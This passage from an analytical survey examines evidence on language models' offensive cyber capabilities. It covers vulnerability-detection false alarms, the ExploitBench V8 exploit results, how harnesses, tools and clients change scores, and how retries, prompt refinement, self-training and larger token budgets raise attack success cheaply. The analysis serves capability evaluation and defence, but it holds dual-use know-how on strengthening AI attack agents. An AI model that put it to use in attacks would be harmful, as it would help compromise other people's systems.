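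False alarms matter because most code is safe. Suppose that one function in 1,000 is vulnerable and that Fort's rates hold everywhere. In 1,000 functions, the models would flag the vulnerable one and 999 × 12/18 = 666 safe ones. A reviewer would have to read 667 reports, only one of them correct. Without the models, the reviewer would have to read all 1,000 functions, so the models would save only a third of the work.

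The real rate is probably lower, because the patched function is almost identical to a vulnerable one and most functions contain nothing so suspicious. The 18 runs also all used the same function, so they don't amount to 18 independent tests. But to produce no more false alarms than true findings in this example, a model could flag at most one safe function in 999. GPT-OSS-120b's record of three clean runs doesn't show that it comes close to this, since a model that wrongly flagged 60% of safe functions would still have three clean runs about 6% of the time.

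Fort concludes that the system around the model is essential because it has to catch these errors, and his evidence for a filtering step is good. These tests don't support his broader claim, which suits AISLE's business, that the advantage lies in the system and not the model, because he never varied the system. Every model got the same kind of bare call, and their grades on the OpenBSD flaw still ranged from A+ to F. If anything, that is evidence that the choice of model matters.

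### Does isolating the code do the hard part?

Critics objected that Fort had done the hard part by choosing the right function and hinting at the flaw. In the forum thread *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, one commenter compared the models' remaining task to telling a needle from a single straw. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that people often cited the tests as evidence for far more than Fort had claimed.

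Fort had already conceded part of this, writing that his results are an upper bound on what the models would achieve in an autonomous search. He replies that a well-designed harness narrows the search before the model makes a judgement, and that both AISLE's and Anthropic's harnesses do this. This is partly right, but Anthropic's harness ranked whole files, and its prompt was essentially just a request to find a vulnerability.

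Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) directly tests the objection. Semgrep gave five models the same two flaws, either within the complete source file or as a single function, and ran each model eight times in each condition. With the whole file, the models named the right function as their main finding in 2 of 40 runs for FreeBSD and 1 of 40 for OpenBSD. With the function alone, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the FreeBSD flaw every time. The OpenBSD flaw remained difficult. Gemini missed it in all eight runs, and Opus 4.6 explained it completely in only one. Semgrep's scoring somewhat understates the whole-file results, because Opus 4.6 reached the right FreeBSD function in seven of eight runs after first naming something else.

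So narrowing the view from a file to a function matters a great deal, but a person doesn't have to do it. In Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, the model divides a file into chunks and a separate agent examines each chunk, with the rest of the code available for reference. Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in three of three runs this way, although it had named the wrong function in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file runs. GPT-5.4 missed the flaw in all three of its runs. Both models found the FreeBSD flaw every time. However, Vidoc chose the file and doesn't report how many false alarms came from the other chunks, of which there were 41 in the FreeBSD case.

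Fort replied more fully by removing the hand-picked function from his own tests. His *System Over Model* describes nano-analyzer, a program that passes every source file to a cheap model. The model summarises the file, lists suspected flaws, then reviews each one several times while searching the rest of the code for evidence.

Three models took the patched-code test both ways, which allows a rough comparison.

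| GPT-OSS-20b, GPT-OSS-120b and Qwen3 32B combined | Found the flaw | Reported it in patched code |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated function, single call | 9 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Whole file, with nano-analyzer | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 |

The harness missed more but raised fewer false alarms, which is sensible when real flaws are rare. But the last column makes the harness look better than it is, because for the whole file Fort counts only reports of this one flaw. A model could have reported a dozen nonexistent flaws elsewhere in the file and still scored perfectly.

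Fort then scanned the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files. Hundreds of findings survived the automatic review, and he checked the 30 to 40 the program was most confident about. Some were real. A maintainer confirmed one bug, and FreeBSD's security team was investigating another, a memory-safety error about 26 years old. Fort doesn't say how many of the 30 to 40 were false. He says nano-analyzer reliably detected only a handful of the vulnerabilities AISLE had previously found in the encryption library OpenSSL, and he doesn't report that it found the OpenBSD flaw. His reply works for flaws like the FreeBSD one, but he hasn't shown that it works for subtle ones.

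clearbluejar, in *System Over Model, Tested*, fills in some of the missing numbers. This independent researcher, who sells a course on such methods, ran nano-analyzer on about 50 FreeBSD files with two open models. With Gemma 4 31B, 30 findings passed review. clearbluejar read all 30 against the source code and found one real defect, which wasn't the famous flaw. Gemma had missed that one by imagining a length check that isn't in the code. When clearbluejar repeated the scan of that file, Gemma found the flaw in 17 runs out of 17.

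The reruns are a reason to be cautious about results from single runs, including Fort's OpenBSD grades. Some of the changes in the models' rankings between his tests could be luck. The false alarms were harder to get rid of than the miss. clearbluejar added a stage in which the same model had to trace each suspected flaw back to something an attacker controls, and this reduced the 30 findings to five. In a separate check, the new stage kept the real FreeBSD flaw in all five runs. These results support Fort's view more directly than his first tests did, because only the system around the model changed.

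### From a crash to control

Recognising a flaw is an early step, and Fort tested the later steps only by asking questions. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) skips the search for a flaw and measures how far an agent gets afterwards. Its 41 tasks use old vulnerabilities in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, with its normal defences switched on. The agent gets a short description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it. It then has 300 turns, each with some reasoning and one tool call.

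Exploit developers usually build *primitives*, which are reusable operations such as reading any chosen place in memory. V8 makes this harder with a sandbox of its own, which confines JavaScript objects to one region of memory so that corrupting them doesn't immediately give access to the rest of the process. The 16 capabilities form a ladder in five groups:

- reaching the code that the patch changed (two capabilities);
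- triggering the flaw (three);
- building primitives inside the sandbox (four);
- building primitives that work outside it (five);
- taking control of what the program executes (two).

A program, rather than a person or a language model, grades the result. To test whether an agent can read memory, for instance, the grader puts a random number in memory and checks whether the exploit returns it. It repeats this three times with the memory rearranged, so an address copied from a published exploit would fail.

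The table shows the number of flaws, out of 41, on which each model achieved at least one capability in the first four groups, and the number on which it ran its own code. Each model had three runs per flaw.

| Model | Reached the code | Triggered the flaw | Primitives inside the sandbox | Primitives outside | Ran its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
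| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 38 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 40 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Almost every model reaches the right code, but this is weak evidence of skill because the patch shows where to look. Some patches include a test that triggers the flaw. The models' results differ more on later steps, most of all on getting past the sandbox. Mythos Preview did this on 21 flaws, while the other eight models together did it on two.

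Lee and Brumley also ran a version in which the harness sent the agent reminders, for example to continue if it stopped early. In that version, Mythos Preview ran its own code on 16 flaws. Cheng and colleagues give a total of 21 because they count a flaw if any run in either version succeeded. The 18 is better for comparing models under plain conditions, and the 21 is better for judging what Mythos Preview can do with more tries. Anthropic ran the trials of its own models, and Lee and Brumley checked the records.

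When GPT-5.5 used OpenAI's own harness, it completed one exploit, on a flaw it had already come within one step of exploiting. Bugcrowd, a security company where Brumley also works, says that GPT-5.5 bypassed the sandbox for around half of the vulnerabilities. That conflicts with the paper. Bugcrowd may have meant primitives *inside* the sandbox, which GPT-5.5 built on 22 flaws when it got reminders. Bugcrowd sells AI companies training environments for these skills, so it benefits if they want their models to improve.

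Lee and Brumley think the weaker models lack reasoning ability rather than time, since many failed runs ended with turns to spare. Unused turns are weak evidence by themselves, because a model may give up early, as Opus 4.7 often did on ExploitGym. But the reminders got Opus 4.7 past the sandbox on only one flaw, so giving up can't be its main problem here. The weaker models' results also depended on the kind of flaw. They did best on flaws where V8 mistakes one type of data for another when running WebAssembly, a compact language that browsers support alongside JavaScript. They built no primitives from flaws in V8's optimising compiler, which require reasoning about several stages of compilation at once. Mythos Preview completed exploits for both kinds.

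These results don't show where the extra ability came from. Write-ups of many of these flaws are public, and rearranging the memory can't stop a model from using a technique it remembers. Lee and Brumley read the records and saw agents using general exploitation techniques from their training data, much as a human researcher would, but they don't claim to have ruled out memorisation in every case.

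The gap at the sandbox may not last. *ExploitBench* (AppSec Adventures, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview averaged about 9.9 of the 16 capabilities, or 62%. LLM Stats lists a self-reported score of 78% for Claude Fable 5, a later Anthropic model, though the two scores may not measure the same thing.

### Which steps separate models

In 2024, exploiting a flaw looked easy for GPT-4 and finding one looked hard. The 2026 results seem to show the reverse, but much of the difference comes from the targets. Lee and Brumley point out that exploiting a web application is often essentially a single step. Most of the flaws in Fang and colleagues' study were of that kind, while exploiting V8 requires a long chain of steps.

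Many models, including some that cost a few cents per million tokens, can now recognise a simple memory error when shown the function that contains it. Larger models can also often trigger a known flaw when they have the patch. Models differ more in how well they spot subtle flaws like the OpenBSD one and recognise that code is safe, and they differ most in how well they build exploits against a well-defended target.

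Models also rank differently at recognizing flaws than at building exploits. In Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos*, which covers a single class of web flaw, Mythos placed 15th of 17 for the share of known flaws it found. This is weak evidence, because Semgrep scored Mythos by a different method and ran it in a product that looks for many other kinds of flaw at the same time.

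Fort argues that defenders need exploits much less often than they need reliable discovery and patching, so the gap in exploit building matters less to them. But building exploits also helps make discovery reliable, because it filters out false alarms. Semgrep notes that a working exploit shows that a suspected flaw is real. For memory errors, an input that triggers the flaw does much the same, so a model that can produce one can discard many of its own mistakes before anyone has to read them. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview triggered 37 flaws and Haiku 4.5 triggered five. With a weaker model, the rest of the system has to do the filtering, as it does at AISLE.

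## Changing the tools and the harness

Fort's first tests couldn't show how much the system around a model matters, because he never changed it. Since 2024, other researchers have changed the tools, the instructions or the harness and found effects of widely varying size.

### The first experiments

Google's Project Naptime, published in June 2024, gave a model many of the tools a human vulnerability researcher uses: a code browser, a Python interpreter and a debugger. Google's agent scored 1.00 out of 1 on the buffer-overflow tests in Meta's CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, where the best published score had been 0.05. Naptime also allowed repeated attempts, so the gain didn't come from tools alone. The project grew into Big Sleep, an agent that found a previously unknown flaw in the database program SQLite later that year.

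EnIGMA, an agent that Abramovich and colleagues introduced in 2024, added interactive sessions for debuggers and remote servers. A debugger needs a session that stays open while the user sends one command after another, but many agents could only run a command and wait for it to finish. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives EnIGMA's score on NYU CTF Bench, a set of 200 CTFs from a competition held between 2017 and 2023, as 13.5% and reports that the interactive tools helped in ablations. *CyberEvolver* (2026) puts the best score in the benchmark's original paper at 5%, but EnIGMA used a newer model as well as better tools.

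In December 2024 the non-profit Palisade Research published *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*. It reported a score of 95% on InterCode-CTF, a set of high-school-level puzzles, with ordinary tools, simple prompting and several attempts per puzzle. EnIGMA had reached 72% on the same benchmark. The earlier scores had evidently understated what models of that period could do, even with a simple harness.

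### Ten models on 200 tasks

These early studies mostly compared whole systems. A factorial experiment changes several things in combination, so that researchers can estimate the effect of each one separately. Merves, Conaway and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Capability Benchmarking of Frontier Large Language Models for Offensive Cyber Tasks*, ran one in April 2026 with ten models from seven companies and all 200 NYU CTF Bench tasks. They started from D-CIPHER, a harness in which one agent plans and others carry out parts of the plan, and added agents that look for suitable tools during a run. They then examined the effects of:

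- the operating system, either Ubuntu (a general-purpose version of Linux) or Kali (a version for security testing), with more than 100 security tools installed;
- auto-prompting, in which an agent writes the opening instructions for each task;
- written tips for each category of puzzle;
- the choice of models for planning and execution, which could be the same or different.

Kali raised the score by 9.5 percentage points, or 19 more tasks out of 200. Auto-prompting and category tips often lowered scores when the agent already had good tools. Pairing a stronger planner with a weaker executor, or the reverse, didn't help meaningfully.

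Claude Opus 4.5 solved the most tasks (59%), followed by Gemini 3 Pro (52%). The gap between them is smaller than the average gain from Kali. If both models gained that much, Gemini on Kali would have outscored Opus on Ubuntu. But tools of this kind can't account for most of the progress on the benchmark. The best score has risen by 54 points since the original paper, more than five times the gain from Kali. Better models, better harnesses and recall of old solutions could all have contributed to the rest.

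Kali's tools save the agent from having to write its own. A simple decoder is easy to write, but a decompiler, which turns compiled software back into readable code, is very hard. The model must still know how to use the tools, and a success rate alone doesn't show whether an agent failed because it lacked the right tool or because it used the tool badly. *KaliBench* tests knowledge of the tools separately by describing a job and checking whether the model produces the one correct command for it. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) reviewed 100 papers and found that only 1% reported how accurately the agent called its tools, although nearly all the systems used tools.

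Merves and colleagues acknowledge that the scores behind their ranking partly reflect how well each model works with the harness and with the software connection to its provider. A model that formats its tool requests in an unexpected way can lose points on a puzzle it understands.

### Randomness and response length

A harness also controls the model's text-generation settings. In *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents*, Shao, Rani and colleagues (2025) varied three of these settings, again using D-CIPHER, on CTFTiny, a selection of 50 tasks from NYU CTF Bench. *Temperature* controls how random the choice of each token is, *top-p* can restrict the choice to the more likely tokens, and the token limit caps the length of a response.

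Claude Sonnet 4 solved the most tasks, 38, at the default settings, which combined the highest temperature and top-p tested with a limit of 4,096 tokens. It solved about 32 to 34 at most of the lower top-p values. Shao and colleagues suggest that randomness helps a strong model explore. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the same default configuration scored highest in all three comparisons and a single lucky run could explain all three results.

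Changing temperature or top-p had little effect on GPT-4.1, which never solved more than 21 tasks. Doubling its token limit to 8,192, however, halved its score from 20 tasks to 10, so an evaluator who tested only the higher limit would have underestimated the model. Shao and colleagues suspect that longer responses distract it.

Even so, the choice of model mattered more than any of these settings. With the default settings, scores ranged from 4 tasks for Llama 4 Maverick to 38 for Claude Sonnet 4. Shao and colleagues also had a language model classify the reasons for failure. The most common was a gap in knowledge, followed by failure to develop an exploit, while faults in the test environment were among the rarest. A model's classification of another model's failures isn't very reliable, but the results suggest that adjusting the settings wouldn't have made most of the failed runs succeed.

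### The same model with different clients

HexStrike-AI is an open-source server that gives a model access to more than 150 security tools through a *client*, a program that passes on the model's requests and returns the results. *Determinants and Limits of LLM Security-Tool Orchestration* (Gerard, Zeghaider and Guo, 2026) tries to separate the effects of the model, the client and the rules about which tools the agent may use. The study ran 86 puzzles from the student competition picoCTF with three combinations of model and client under three sets of rules, for a total of 774 trials.

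Two of the combinations ran the same DeepSeek model on the same puzzles and server but with different clients, and one solved 2.1 times as many puzzles as the other. Someone who had seen only the worse client's results would have badly underestimated the model.

Gerard and colleagues then diagnosed the failures, corrected existing tools, changed how the agent behaved and added 11 new tools. When they reran the failed trials, the overall success rate rose from 55.4% to 72.0%. They attribute the remaining failures to reasoning or to the test environment, not to missing tools. That conclusion is better supported than a guess from the logs, because they had supplied the tools that seemed to be missing. But it doesn't prove that the model reasoned badly, since a poor client could still have failed to pass on information the model needed.

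The gain is also somewhat inflated. Only the failures got a second run, so the score could only rise, and some of those trials would have succeeded the second time without any improvements. In a separate check, Gerard and colleagues ran 20 cases three times each, and three of the 20 gave mixed results. If 15% of all trials had a 50% chance of success, half of these (7.5% of the total) would fail at first, and half of those would succeed on a rerun, so luck would account for nearly 4 of the 16.6 points. The improvements probably produced most of the rest, but Gerard and colleagues designed them while looking at the same 86 puzzles, so we should expect a smaller gain on new ones.

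They also say that the client effect might not hold for models other than DeepSeek. A comparison by the cloud security company Wiz suggests that it holds for at least one other model. Wiz's *Cyber Model Arena* runs models in several harnesses, none of which has specialised security tools. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 42% in a simple loop with only a command line, and 59.3% in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

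The size of that gap depended heavily on the task. Sonnet 5 scored about 77% in both harnesses when attacking live web interfaces, but on a set of public web puzzles it scored 30% in the simple loop and 68% in Claude Code. Wiz stops every run after 1,000 seconds, so a slow harness may lose points on tasks the model could have finished. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored almost the same in the simple loop (77.2%) as in Antigravity, Google's own programming agent (77.0%).

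### Specialised harnesses and newer models

Many comparisons change the model and the harness together. For example, an earlier RAND study found that people gained little from the language models of 2025 when attempting offensive security tasks. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) found that the agents available in April 2026 made these skills much more widely accessible. These results don't show how much of the change came from better models and how much from running them as agents.

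Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026) tried to separate the two in *Baselines Before Architecture*. They used the XBOW benchmark, a set of 104 deliberately vulnerable web applications, each hiding a flag. Every run used a new random flag, so a model couldn't succeed by remembering an old one. They first ran GPT-5 in three general programming agents, Codex, OpenCode and Pi, on the same operating system with the same tools available. They then compared Codex with the published scores of two specialised security harnesses. MAPTA divides the work between agents with different roles and requires proof of each finding, while PentestGPT V2 adds 38 tools, a memory and a search through possible attack plans. Finally, they ran newer models in Codex.

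| Change | Held fixed | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pi to Codex | GPT-5 | 50.0% | 67.3% | 17.3 |
| OpenCode to Codex | GPT-5 | 53.4% | 67.3% | 13.9 |
| Codex to MAPTA | GPT-5 | 67.3% | 76.9% | 9.6 |
| Codex to PentestGPT V2 | GPT-5.2 | 79.8% | 85.0% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 | Codex | 67.3% | 79.8% | 12.5 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 | Codex | 67.3% | 92.3% | 25.0 |

Switching from one general agent to another raised the score more than adding specialised security machinery did, so the apparent value of a specialised harness depends on the baseline. MAPTA beats Codex by 9.6 points, but its lead would have been 26.9 points if Dhakal and colleagues had chosen Pi as their baseline.

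Better design explains only part of Codex's advantage. Codex worked longer on tasks that the other two agents abandoned, and it cost about 2.3 times as much per pass. OpenAI also designed Codex around its own models, which include GPT-5, so a test with another company's model might have produced a smaller gap.

The gains for MAPTA and PentestGPT V2 are the least certain in the table, because Dhakal and colleagues took both scores from other papers. Budgets differed between the studies, and about 40 of the 104 applications needed repairs before they would run. The gain from newer models is more certain, but the spending limit also rose, from $0.75 per task for GPT-5 to $5.00 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 still solved 89 tasks for no more than $0.75 each, so the larger budget explains only part of its lead.

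Dhakal and colleagues also tried adding security instructions to Codex. It solved 70 tasks in each of two passes with its standard instructions, 64 and 58 with a detailed security prompt, and 60 and 68 with a more general one. These results agree with what Merves and colleagues found about prompts, though chance affects scores a lot at this scale. Pi, for example, solved 58 tasks in one pass and 46 in the next with nothing changed. It's safer to conclude that the extra instructions didn't help than that they did harm.

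### A toolkit that a newer model could partly replace

Incalmo, a toolkit for attacking computer networks, takes over much more of the work than a command line or a debugger does. The model gives a broad instruction, such as moving to another computer, and the toolkit carries out the technical steps. Anthropic reports a test of six models on ten simulated networks, most of which had between 25 and 50 computers. No model completed a full attack on any of the networks without Incalmo, but models using it succeeded on nine of the ten.

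In January 2026 Anthropic published a comparison of two of its models, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and the newer Sonnet 4.5, on one of these networks. The network imitates the one at the credit agency Equifax, from which attackers stole data in 2017 through a known flaw the company hadn't patched. With only a command line and Kali's tools, Sonnet 3.5 searched its own machine but never looked for other computers on the network. It concluded that the environment was too restricted and stopped. With Incalmo, the same model completed the whole attack and retrieved files from all 48 databases.

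Sonnet 4.5 succeeded without the toolkit in two of five trials. It recognised the web software on the target, recalled the 2017 flaw without looking it up, wrote a working exploit and reached the databases. It could therefore sometimes do the work that Incalmo had done for the older model.

Anthropic concludes that Sonnet 3.5 already had the strategic reasoning for the attack but lacked the technical knowledge and the ability to solve problems by itself. The claim about knowledge is convincing, since the attack succeeded once Incalmo supplied that knowledge. The claim about strategy is weaker, because Incalmo also offered a short menu of sensible actions. Choosing from a menu takes much less strategy than deciding what to do at an empty command line, where Sonnet 3.5 didn't even look for a target.

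Training data seems to have been an important source of Sonnet 4.5's success without the toolkit, since the model relied on a well-documented flaw and reproduced an existing exploit. Its success therefore doesn't necessarily show better reasoning. Anthropic had also worked on Claude's ability to find, analyse and fix vulnerabilities, and its *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) credits this work with helping Sonnet 4.5 match or outperform the larger Opus 4.1. The work was intended for defence, but the ability to recognise a vulnerable program is also useful to attackers.

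Sonnet 4.5 still often needed the toolkit. Without it, the model failed in three of five trials on the Equifax network and made no meaningful progress on five of the nine networks Anthropic tested.

### Substitutes and complements

A tool is a *substitute* for a model's ability if better models gain less from it, and a *complement* if they gain more. To find out which it is, we need four scores: a weaker and a stronger model, each with and without the tool. The calculation is

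interaction = (strong with tool − strong without) − (weak with tool − weak without).

The tool is a complement if the result is positive and a substitute if it is negative. The invented success rates given earlier for a weak and a strong model have an interaction of 35 points, so those tools are complements.

Anthropic's comparison on the Equifax network lacks one of the four scores, the one for Sonnet 4.5 with Incalmo. If both models always succeeded with the toolkit, the older model would gain 100 points and the newer one 60, an interaction of −40. Incalmo would then be a substitute on this network, as we would expect of a toolkit that mainly contributes knowledge a later model has learned.

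Falling gains aren't always evidence of substitution. Dhakal and colleagues found that specialised harnesses added 9.6 points with GPT-5 and 5.2 points with GPT-5.2, but the two gains came from different harnesses. Scores near the top of a scale also have less room to improve. GPT-5.5 scored 92.3% in Codex, so even a perfect harness could add only 7.7 points. Wiz's result for Gemini 4 Argon is more informative here, because a score of 77% leaves plenty of room for improvement. However, Wiz compared Argon and Sonnet 5 in different pairs of harnesses, so its results don't provide the four scores either.

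Tools that supply information are less likely to be substitutes. In the picture-viewer example, a debugger shows which bytes the overlong caption has overwritten. Even a very capable model can't know this for certain from the source code, because it depends on how the compiler and the operating system arrange the memory. A better model will probably get more out of the debugger, because it can work out how to use the information. The average gain of 9.5 points from Kali doesn't show whether stronger models benefit more, because it could combine large gains for strong models with small ones for weak models, or the reverse.

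### Do tools add ability or only reveal it?

Some tools and harnesses let a model use abilities it already had, while others give it new ones. A command line contains no knowledge of how to attack a particular web application, so when GPT-5.5 breaks into 96 of 104 applications using a general programming agent, the knowledge of what to try must come mainly from the model. Similarly, the better of the two DeepSeek clients can't have added any security knowledge, so the worse one must have limited the model's performance.

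Incalmo is different because its toolkit already contained the technical steps. Sonnet 3.5 could do something with Incalmo that it couldn't do alone, and it isn't useful to call this a hidden ability of the model. Most of Kali's tools fall between these cases, because experts wrote the programs but the model has to choose one, run it correctly and interpret the output.

A weak harness can make a model look less capable than it is, because any part of the harness can cause a failure that looks like the model's own. Suppose the agent testing the picture viewer uses a client that cuts off long outputs. The crash report arrives without the line that names the faulty function, the model guesses wrongly, and the evaluators record that it can't analyse crashes. A low score therefore reflects only what the model could do in that harness. This matters most when a company is deciding whether a model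 is safe to release, because users may connect the model to a better harness a week later.

A harness full of expert knowledge can overstate the model's own ability. Debatty (2026), in *Experimenting with AI driven pentesting*, notes that HexStrike-AI includes a decision engine that analyses the target and selects a testing strategy. If an agent succeeds by following that strategy, some of the credit belongs to the people who wrote the engine. Anthropic acknowledges a more serious version of this problem with Incalmo, because some of its tools were built with the test networks in mind. Those tools may make the whole system look more capable than it would be on a real network, where an attacker would need to add new ones.

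The right harness depends on what the evaluator wants to know. To estimate the danger from attackers, an evaluator should use the best general-purpose toolkit available, because attackers can use it too. Someone measuring what the model itself contributes should start with a good general agent and ordinary tools, then add specialised parts one at a time while keeping the budget the same.

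## Feedback, repeated attempts and computing budget

Comparisons between harnesses need a fixed computing budget because a larger budget alone can raise a score. With a larger budget, an agent can see the results of more actions, start again more often, or change its approach after a failure. Researchers call all three feedback, but they work differently.

### Three meanings of feedback

In the picture-viewer example, an agent could benefit from feedback in three ways:

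- *Results within one attempt.* The agent uses each error message to choose its next action, such as repairing a faulty header, and remembers what it has tried so far.
- *Independent retries.* The agent starts from nothing each time, with no memory of earlier attempts, until a *verifier* (an automatic check for success) accepts one of them.
- *Changes between attempts.* Someone, or the model itself, reads the record of a failed attempt and changes the agent before the next one, perhaps by adding a note about headers to its instructions.

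Independent retries use the least information because the agent receives no feedback on why an attempt failed. Reinforcement learning also uses feedback, but it does so to change the model's weights during training.

Offensive security is well suited to feedback, repeated attempts and extra computing because success is easy to check. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) points out that an attacker usually knows at once when an attack has worked, because it gives them access or information they shouldn't have. By contrast, someone who wants the best of 20 essays has to read all 20. An attacker can also run many targets on their own machine and restart them after every attempt.

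A captured flag and a crash are both good signals, but a crash is more useful while the agent is still working towards a successful attack. The crash report usually shows where the memory error happened, which helps the agent plan its next step. If the flag is missing, the agent learns only that the whole attack failed.

### What repeated attempts can show

Repetition alone can raise a score. For independent attempts, pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance of success on each attempt and k is the number of attempts. With p = 0.05 and k = 20, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.95^20, or 36%, so pass@20 is about 64%. The score rises from 5% to 64% even though the agent learns nothing between attempts and still has a 5% chance of success on the twentieth.

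The 64% success rate over 20 attempts is useful only to someone who can tell which attempt succeeded. Without a verifier, they would have to pick one at random and would be right 5% of the time. If a verifier accepts every real success but also 5% of failed attempts, then out of 1,000 attempts it will accept 50 successes and about 48 failures, so nearly half of what it accepts will be wrong.

Repeated attempts usually help less than the formula predicts, because tasks differ in difficulty and the same model with the same prompt tends to repeat its mistakes. In *Cyber-Zero* (2025), a model with 14 billion parameters and extra training on security tasks solved 7.7% of NYU CTF Bench with one attempt per task and 9.6% with two, while the formula would have predicted 14.8%. Without the extra training, the model solved 2.0% with one attempt and 3.0% with two, which is still less than the trained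 model solved with one.

Researchers can avoid part of this problem by estimating pass@k separately for each task. Wei and colleagues run each puzzle 12 times and calculate the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain at least one success. If three of the 12 attempts succeed, 30 of the 66 possible pairs contain at least one success, so pass@2 for that puzzle is 45%. Averaging these estimates over all puzzles accounts for their differences in difficulty. The method still requires that no attempt influences another.

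### Five ways to spend $36

Wei and colleagues, most of them at Princeton University, wanted to know how much an attacker could improve an agent without help from an expert or a stronger model. They used an open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, and the high-school-level puzzles of InterCode-CTF. They kept 54 puzzles for development and tested the agent on another 36. They spent computing power in five ways:

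- They gave the agent up to ten attempts at each puzzle.
- They let it take more actions within each attempt, up to 30.
- After each failure, the model read the record of that attempt, along with its earlier revisions, and rewrote the instructions for the next one (prompt refinement).
- They trained the model on 33 of its own successful attempts at the development puzzles (self-training).
- The model proposed new workflows for the harness, using the scores of earlier workflows on the development puzzles as a guide.

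The budget was eight hours on an H100 (a high-end AI chip), costing less than $36 in total. The original agent solved 58% of the test puzzles in a single attempt. Within the budget, prompt refinement improved on this the most, by more than 40%, which implies a score of at least 81%.

Much of that gain comes from having more tries, because the 58% is for one attempt and the higher score counts a success in any of several. The comparison between prompt refinement and plain retries is more informative. Refinement solved more puzzles with the same number of attempts, which suggests that the model learned something useful from its failures. But changing the instructions also makes the attempts less alike, which could help even if the changes contained no useful lesson. We could test this by giving the model revisions written for a different puzzle. A small lead could also be luck, because each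 of the 36 puzzles is worth almost three percentage points.

When allowed more actions, the agent often got stuck repeating one command. Self-training with five passes over the 33 examples improved results at every number of attempts. After ten passes, the model did better on single attempts at the development puzzles but worse when it had many attempts (pass@k with a large k), because its solutions had become too similar.

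Retries and prompt refinement also require a target the attacker can reset. A program on the attacker's own computer starts afresh on each attempt, but a login page may lock the account after a few wrong passwords. Wei and colleagues count only one attempt against targets that can't be reset. An attacker can still prepare by training the model or improving the harness on a copy of the target, but this takes more computing power, so a small budget achieves less. The gain of more than 40% applies only to targets that can be reset.

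If a target doesn't reset between attempts, failed attempts can also help later ones. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model use the progress another model had already made on the same system, which saved time and money. The pass@k formula's estimate can therefore be too low as well as too high.

### Adding functions one at a time

Huang, Dave and colleagues (2025), in *From Capabilities to Performance*, looked at feedback within an attempt. They studied penetration testing, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Their three agents each divide the work between several components, and all three run on GPT-4. Huang and colleagues added five functions to each agent, one at a time:

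- a shared memory of earlier results;
- messaging, which passes one component's results to the others;
- conditions on tool calls, which prevent redundant commands;
- adaptive planning, which revises the plan after a failure;
- real-time monitoring of changes on the network.

The table gives the share of subtasks that each agent completed at first and the number of percentage points that each function added.

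| Agent | Original score | Memory | Messaging | Conditions on tool calls | Adaptive planning | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttacker | 25.9% | 12.3 | 15.6 | 14.1 | 27.1 | 5.0 |
| PentestGPT | 41.2% | 13.7 | 16.2 | 12.9 | 11.0 | 5.0 |
| PenHeal | 52.1% | 4.2 | 11.8 | 6.6 | 20.3 | 5.0 |

Adaptive planning, the function that depends most directly on feedback, helped two of the three agents more than any other function did. But for every agent, the original score and the five gains add up to exactly 100%. There is no reason to expect this of separately measured gains, especially when functions such as memory and messaging partly solve the same problem. Huang and colleagues don't explain the match. They may have scaled the gains to fill the gap between each agent's score and 100%, in which case the table doesn't show how much each function would add by itself. Relying on the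 sizes of these gains would be unwise without an explanation or a replication.

The paper's account of why agents failed is more useful. Some agents kept issuing malformed commands even after corrective feedback. Others repeated finished work, and Huang and colleagues attribute 68% of such loops to prompts that didn't specify when to stop.

In other cases, the agents lacked the feedback they needed. None of the six systems tested, which included GPT-4 and Claude used directly, intercepted traffic between two computers, a task that requires reacting to network conditions as they change. The agents worked from text descriptions of the network and couldn't react quickly enough. Better reasoning might have helped them use the information they had, but it couldn't have given them the information they lacked.

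### Larger token budgets

Most evaluators stop an agent after a fixed number of tokens or turns. This limit used to make little difference because models soon got stuck anyway, but in March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that it now matters a great deal. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt on its private tasks, and its partner Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both condensed the agent's earlier history so it could keep working after filling its context window (the amount of text a model can handle at once).

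For about 8% of AISI's tasks, the models succeeded only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of points, so each further gain requires twice as many additional tokens as the one before. A run with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average, which is still a small amount for a serious attacker.

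AISI and Irregular suggest choosing a budget by *cost per success*, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. At $10 per attempt and a 5% success rate, a success costs $200. This figure is high when the budget is very low, because almost no attempts succeed, and it can rise again when the budget is very high, because the agent spends money on attempts that have already gone wrong.

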